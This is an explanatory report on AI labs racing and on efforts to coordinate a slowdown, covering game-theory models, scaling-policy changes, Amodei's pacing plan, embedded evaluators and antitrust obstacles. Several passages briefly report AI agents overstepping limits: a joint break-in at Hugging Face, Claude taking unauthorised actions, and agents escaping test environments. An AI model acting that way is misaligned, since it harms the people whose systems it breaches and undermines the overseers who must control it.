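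Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled this idea in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which includes research and society's preparations, advances at a constant speed *g* that is slower than full racing.

There is no risk of disaster until the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. After that, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk never falls as the leader moves further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at the rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrink at the rate *β* as its rival's does. In the model, *α* is greater than *β*, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Pacing means advancing capability at speed *g*, the same speed as safety.

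The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number that measures how dangerous it is to race forever from a level start. In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 1/2, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, which gives two thresholds, at 0.5 and 1.

The threshold at 0.5 comes from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this threshold, the firms never settle into permanent pacing, and both make more money by racing even after accounting for the risk of disaster. Neither firm would want an agreement to pace, even an enforced one, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public might still want one, since the model includes only the firms' profits.

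The threshold at 1 comes from (1 − *g*)*α*, the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. Above the threshold, pacing is still an equilibrium, but permanent racing no longer is, because a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

Between the thresholds, as in the stag hunt, either pacing or racing can last. In a case with a hazard of 0.9, the leader can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start. A leader that expects no cooperation will therefore race, even though the loss is small.

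If the hazard can never rise above the upper threshold, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Both pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. The threat is believable because a firm's best reply to a racing rival is to race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with the hazard limited in this way, firms that start level can pace forever if and only if both earn more from pacing than from racing. Profit-seeking firms could then pace without government help, provided each immediately sees what the other does.

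The firms may also have to slow down before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. Past that point, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up so much growth, and facing so much risk in the meantime, that the firms prefer to keep racing. Faster progress in safety makes it more attractive to keep capabilities in step with safety, mainly because the firms give up less growth by doing so. Patience also helps, because the danger of racing increases with time.

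#### Hidden progress and mistrust

A firm can gain more by cheating if its rival takes longer to notice. If firms see each other's models only after a six-month delay and *g* is 1/2, a cheater can secretly build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, with the same limit on the hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. The delay matters for companies that keep their strongest models internal, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company, could shorten it.

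In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous. The two models reach different results because the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can respond to what they learn. But an evaluator who measures a company's progress would also show rivals how close the race is, which could reassure companies that want to slow down and tempt a less cautious one to speed up.

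Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had already studied firms that may not trust each other. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If firms see each other stop immediately, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop in time to leave some chance of avoiding disaster. If they take too long to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

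The paper then supposes that each firm would stop if the other did, but that each fears its rival is a "crazy type" that never will. If the firms trust each other little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection does not always help these firms. At intermediate levels of trust, it can make each firm prefer to wait for the other to stop first, because each loses little by waiting. Stopping immediately may then no longer be an equilibrium for the two firms, and only much faster detection would make it one again. Better monitoring may therefore need to come with an agreement to stop at the same time.

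### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much faster three competing labs would go than under a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its compute to use for capabilities research. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If the labs use 50% for capabilities research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

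Delay gives safety research time to build up. In the model, a one-year delay cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. However, a slower lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, so slowing down helps only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, as it does with Gan's main numbers. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, racing labs would not slow down, and a common rule would not slow them down either.

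Two forces make the labs go faster than would be best for them as a group. First, they compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of their total value, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. Second, a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three labs, but each lab considers only its own loss, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

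To compare these forces, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk at each moment. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because the labs' only loss is getting their money later. A lab that chooses for itself and ignores the other two labs' losses requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. The prize raises the requirement by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3.

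The general formula is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the total value, and *κ* measures how strongly arriving early affects the odds. The next table shows the resulting speeds and risks.

| Situation | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
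| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

When Gan removes the prize for speed first, this closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs first took the full danger of their own research into account, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then close only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is about 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

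These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the contest's large role follows partly from Gan's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capabilities research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces that spending. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10% for catastrophic outcomes, though these estimates are not for a race at full speed.

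#### More labs, more safety work and open source

In Gan's model, two labs would spend 11% of their compute on capabilities research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four or five labs, the share spent on research rises to the maximum of 95% and the risk to 81%. These figures assume that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as their numbers grow, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

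Extra safety work loses some of its benefit because the labs use part of the added safety to go faster. If every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would cut it to 4%. Gan therefore concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

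Publishing research can, surprisingly, slow the labs down. Suppose every lab immediately shares every capabilities finding. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves all three labs forward, so a lab deciding whether to speed up weighs the whole shared danger against its own gain from arriving earlier. The labs then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

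Gan calls this open source, but it requires much more openness than releasing an open-weight model. Companies usually release open-weight models after a delay and keep some of their research private, which brings back part of the contest. Published findings also reach foreign competitors. Gan's model covers only the danger that developers lose control of their AI, so it leaves out people who might misuse the findings. It also doesn't explain how a lab would pay for research that its rivals get for free.

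#### What the lone lab loses

Gan also calculates the effect of one lab slowing to the common rule's pace alone. Its two rivals reduce their research share from 50% to only 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three labs would bring.

The lone lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1% under Gan's formulas. The table below uses the same formulas to compare the labs' expected earnings, on a scale where a lab in the three-way race is worth 100.

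| Situation | Value of the lab that slows first | Value of each rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 100 | 100 |
| One lab slows | about 80 | about 210 |
| All three slow | about 330 | about 330 |

If one of the three labs slows down alone, a catastrophe becomes much less likely, but that lab loses about a fifth of its expected value while each rival's more than doubles. All three would do far better if they all slowed down, but each would then gain by speeding up again. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a voluntary pledge would fail here.

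*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, largely because its firms can change speed when a rival cheats. In Gan's model, each lab makes one choice and keeps to it, so none can threaten to retaliate. Real companies can change speed, but they can't always tell when a rival has cheated.

### Could the leaders simply agree?

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubted in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) that coordination is as hard as people assume. Grace pointed out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei lead AI companies while warning that AI could be a huge danger to humanity. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was a world team champion at the negotiation game Diplomacy. Grace asked whether these four, if they decided to pause together, would really fail to persuade the other people they need or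 to work out how to check compliance. China's leader would have to take part too, but Grace saw no obvious reason why the four couldn't talk to him.

The theory partly supports Grace. If the leaders mean what they say about the danger, *D* is very large for them, and they are in a stag hunt or an even easier situation. A credible conversation could then be enough to change what they do.

Two of them have spoken in favour of a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026, where Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. We can't tell from these answers which game the companies are in, because both sides prefer joint pacing to a joint race in a prisoner's dilemma too, by 4.25 to 1.25 in the example.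 The games differ in whether a company would keep pacing if it could cheat without anyone noticing.

A leader's fears may also differ from the company's incentives. Anthropic has huge computing bills, and OpenAI needs investors to cover its losses. A chief executive who fears a loss of 30 may depend on lenders and shareholders who act as if it were 10. Four leaders could probably still arrange a short pause, but a long one would need the support of the people who finance their companies.

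A developer outside the deal could also undermine it. If that developer worried less about a catastrophe, it could race ahead while the others slowed down, and its reward would grow as they fell behind. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that even a deal that includes every developer might conflict with competition law.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that dangerous AI research can look exactly like safety research or work on a narrow system until it crosses a critical line, which makes compliance with a pause hard to check. By contrast, if someone used a nuclear weapon, other countries would know within minutes and could strike back. In the terms of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the delay before rivals notice AI research would be very long. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* also argues that even if companies could verify a pause, each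 would still do better by continuing. That holds in the two-company game when the loss from a catastrophe is 10, but not when it is 30 and the rival paces.

The argument about detection is the strongest reply to Grace, but it does not make an agreement impossible. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can hold despite any delay in detection if the danger is high enough. At lower levels of danger, companies would need to see each other's internal progress sooner. The leaders Grace named could help with this before reaching a full agreement by letting embedded evaluators into their companies and allowing them to tell rivals what they find.

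## What have AI companies done when they promised or urged restraint?

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. No leading company stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI each later wrote down conditions for holding back, then loosened them in case their rivals did not hold back too. Then, in September 2026, leaders of four of the biggest AI companies said on the same day that they wanted to slow down.

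### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, organised the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories wanted every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and wanted outsiders to be able to check the pause. They called on governments to impose one if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk.

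Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail, but added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

No lab released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, but the letter was probably not the reason. Such models take a long time to build, and Google kept training despite the signatories' request to stop. A lab that stopped would have fallen behind, and it could not have checked whether the others had stopped too.

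### Promises with conditions

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised in advance to stop if its own models became too dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

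Anthropic never announced a pause under this rule. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required. The rule may have encouraged Anthropic to prepare those safeguards, but the company did not have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model.

OpenAI had adopted a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In an April 2025 update, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that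 the clause drew criticism.

Those conditions would prevent OpenAI from simply copying a careless rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps people break into computers, with no limits on its use. OpenAI could reason that relaxing its own limits would add little danger, since attackers can already use the rival's model. This might be true, but every other company could reason the same way, and the least careful release could then lower standards across the industry.

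Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *TIME* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

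Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", and the company revised the policy four more times between April and July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

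Anthropic argues like a hunter in the stag hunt who expects the others to leave their posts. This gives a company a good reason not to pause alone, but the public has less reason to agree that it shouldn't. In Gan's model, a lab that slowed down alone still made a catastrophe much less likely, and the lab itself bore most of the loss.

The revised policy relies more on published goals and risk reports. Anthropic has met at least one of these goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build its own method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic finished on 6 October. A goal like this takes money and staff time but, unlike a pause, does not require the company to hold anything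 back.

OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of risk until it had better controls. This policy faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the models in the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm that they had. After finding early signs of critical hacking abilities in Astra in August, it restricted work on that model but continued its research on others. By late September, it was selling GPT-6 Astra.

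### The July 2026 letter

On 4 June 2026, less than four months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Axios describes Anthropic as the first frontier company to do so explicitly. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic thought a pause would work only when everyone took part.

Employees of several companies made a similar argument on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

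The signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down, so the CBS News headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* overstated their request. Peter Wildeford, who works for an AI policy group and had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support that pause when the time came.

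More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a rough count from the first evening, by which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. SpaceX, which by then owned Musk's xAI, was absent. Some people seem to have been nervous about signing, since 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that day.

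OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. It was easy for the companies to support because it committed them to nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, thought it played down the danger. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz replied that so many people had signed because of the careful wording, which let them support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one.

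The government caused some of the delays that summer. According to Nolan, officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, shortly after export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. Other delays followed accidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorised actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping". Fortune (2026) described two companies competing to look more concerned about safety without losing customers to a more capable model.

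### Amodei's plan and the leaders who backed it

On 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could take over computers across the entire internet.

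His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

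#### Why he had rejected the 2023 pause

Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their behaviour to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

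This is a reasonable point about laboratory work. Many failures that safety researchers now study, such as the agents' joint attack on Hugging Face, could not have happened with GPT-4. But the 2023 signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce, and they wanted governments to get better at overseeing AI. Companies could have begun this work with weaker models. Three years later, Amodei and more than a thousand others signed a statement saying that the world still lacked the tools for pacing.

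#### What embedded evaluators can do

Under Amodei's first step, evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge both how its models are trained and how the finished models behave. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI made the same commitment. By the end of November, Anthropic had brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

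Such access could show whether a promised delay happened, which outsiders can't tell from a company's releases. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Unlike those supervisors, who work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, the evaluators are at Anthropic by the company's invitation. Anthropic can also limit what the public learns, as it did with METR's October report on the speed of the company's research.

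#### Nine hours of agreement

Three of Amodei's competitors endorsed his essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei published. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, a few months before he announced xAI, although Berkowitz writes that he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

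Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News. The leaders who supported one did not agree on a speed. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety checks have significant costs. By this standard, a company that does more safety work and releases its models a little later is pacing, even if its models improve faster every year.

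### The White House Accord

On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Deadlines followed on 3 December. According to a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

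The Accord extends part of Amodei's first step to companies that had not volunteered for it. The Accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, which probably made it easier for Meta to join even though Zuckerberg objected to a slowdown.

Less than two months after the Accord, Axios reported on fears among Anthropic and OpenAI employees about their companies' unreleased models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but neither company promised to stop training.

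### What Anthropic did in November

Six days after Axios published those fears, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It describes what Anthropic had already delayed, and it proposes legislation based on five principles.

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
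- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- The government would pace the frontier, either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by stopping new models that lack matching safeguards.

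Amodei prefers the last option because companies could then move faster by improving their safeguards. CyberScoop reports that he suggested giving a federal AI standards centre the power to decide when a pause is justified.

#### Fourteen days or ninety

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors, although Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

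A wait delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, then in a 14-day wait they do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose 2.3 days. They would lose 10 days in a 60-day wait and 15 in a 90-day wait. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 7 days in the 14-day wait and 45 in the 90-day wait. The rule therefore slows research most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when the danger of losing control is greatest.

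These losses add up over several generations of models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes estimates by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. If the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that these are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

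The wait also has a loophole. It covers only models that advance the frontier, and only their use in research meant to improve capabilities (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety researchers can use a new model on the first day, which is sensible, but much of their work also makes models more capable. Somebody has to decide which projects count as capabilities research, and an embedded evaluator could check those decisions better than anyone outside the company would.

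#### The training delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend, and to protect the weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

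The forecasters' model gives a much smaller effect: Lifland reports that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and its existing models can keep improving through post-training. Both assessments could be right, since six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead over its competitors but make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous model.

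A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic had announced the pause so publicly that employees would probably expose it if it were fake. The evaluators could settle this if Anthropic let them publish when it had planned to start the run and how it used the computers instead.

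Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, not to the paused releases, though CyberScoop's headline combines the two. Amodei did not say when releases would resume.

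### Did anything slow down?

Release dates since September show little sign of an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of safety concerns, but by mid-November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2. Meta, whose chief executive had never supported the plan, introduced its most capable models on 12 October.

Google's record fits least well with what its leaders said. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's direction on 12 September, but on 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). However, Google at first limited one strong model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users. Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index, so Google's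 recent releases were not all minor updates.

Releases are an imperfect measure of restraint. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, so some models released in October were probably well into development when Amodei published his first essay. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its training delay are also too recent to have affected any product. Evidence about research would be more useful, and the best available evidence suggests it is speeding up. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before.

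Even so, Altman could say that OpenAI had paced itself, because he promised progress slower than it could have been, and nobody outside the company knows how fast it could have gone. OpenAI and Anthropic did give up some speed, since each waited weeks to start selling or training at least one model, but faster research was saving more time than that.

### Sincere, self-serving or too weak?

The companies may act this way because their leaders want everyone to slow down but will not fall far behind to achieve it. Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic along these lines in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. If Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a less careful rival does, it would expect dropping out to make the outcome worse. Dearnaley also notes that Anthropic has moved many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice.

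Every company can make this argument. If each believes it is the most careful, each has a reason to stay ahead, and the race continues even though all of them would prefer a slower one. Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and recruits, customers and journalists press others to copy it. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that these companies almost always become more interested in the practices.

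The spread of embedded evaluators partly supports him. Anthropic volunteered, OpenAI followed within days, and the Accord then asked six companies to hire auditors. Delays may spread less easily because, unlike an evaluator programme, a delay might put the company that copies it behind its competitors.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspected the companies of self-interest. On 12 September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that their plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape rules in their own favour. Berkowitz also thought that supporting restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to ban the most advanced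 AI.

Amodei's case for pacing gives this suspicion some support. He wrote that coordination would let frontier companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows every company equally would help the leading companies stay ahead. Large companies can also pay for risk assessments and evaluators more easily than small ones.

But other parts of his proposal would be odd choices for a company seeking lenient rules. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points. Anthropic has also partly met Sacks's challenge, since it delayed training and adopted the 14-day wait before any law required it to. OpenAI deserves credit too for postponing GPT-6.1 Astra, though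 the delay was much shorter than the slowdown Altman had seemed to endorse.

The critics most worried about the danger tend to accept that the restraint is real but object that there is far too little of it. Mowshowitz calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a company that races to build more powerful AI to set an example may do more harm by speeding up the race than good by improving safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

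Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement depends heavily on how long it will take to learn to control much more capable models. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and a two-week wait and a six-week delay at one company are only a small part of that. Most of the time would have to come from his second step, in which companies set limits together. He warns that some forms of this would be "legally challenging" without the government's support.

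## May competing companies lawfully agree to slow down?

The legal trouble that Amodei warned of comes mainly from antitrust law, as Americans call the rules that protect competition. A company may slow its own research for any reason, but competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law, even if they all sincerely fear a catastrophe. Slowing down alone is the safest option legally, but it hurts a company the most because its rivals gain ground.

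### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must prove an agreement, though it need not be written or secret. Three companies do not break section 1 if each decides on its own to delay a model after reading the same alarming test result. But if they promise each other to delay, a court has to decide whether their agreement restrains trade unreasonably.

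In a typical cartel, companies agree to produce less so that prices rise. A slowdown in AI might not raise any price, but subscribers also pay for improvements. Suppose competition would have given a $20 subscriber an agent that completes 100 errands a month by spring, but an agreement among rivals holds it to 80. Each errand then costs 25 cents instead of 20, as if the price had risen by 25%.

The US government has previously treated an agreement to slow innovation as a restraint of trade. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the theory at trial. AI companies would have a better motive, because they would be delaying capabilities to make time for protecting the public, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed the protection itself. But motives matter less in antitrust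 law than most people would expect.

### Would a court listen to the safety argument?

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, or outright, without considering why the companies made them. Price-fixing and agreed limits on output are the standard examples. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

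His main authority is *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright. A college sports association had limited how many football games its members could put on television. In this case, however, the Court weighed the limit's effects before striking it down, because sports teams have to cooperate to have anything to sell.

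AI companies could ask for the same treatment, since judges usually condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, and they have no experience with pauses in AI training. But each company can sell a chatbot without its rivals' help, so AI companies have a weaker case for cooperating than football teams do.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession. The case for pacing AI rests on a very similar argument.

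Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies. But the fact that the victims aren't customers could also count against the companies, because courts applying the rule of reason look for benefits to competition, and protecting bystanders isn't obviously one. Companies could more easily defend cooperation that makes the product better for buyers, such as a shared method for stopping agents from leaking customers' data.

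### From shared warnings to a cap on training

Sharing safety findings carries the least legal risk. If OpenAI tells its rivals how its agents got out of their test environment, the others can fix the same flaw without anyone promising to sell less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an existing information-sharing arrangement at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried out safety tests on each other's models.

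The risk grows when companies share commercial plans. If a company tells a rival that it will hold a model back until March, the rival learns how long it can delay its own model without falling behind. Embedded evaluators could run into the same problem, because to reassure other companies that nobody is cheating, they would have to reveal something about a company's internal progress, which is among its most sensitive information. Reporting only whether the company had kept its public commitments would be safer.

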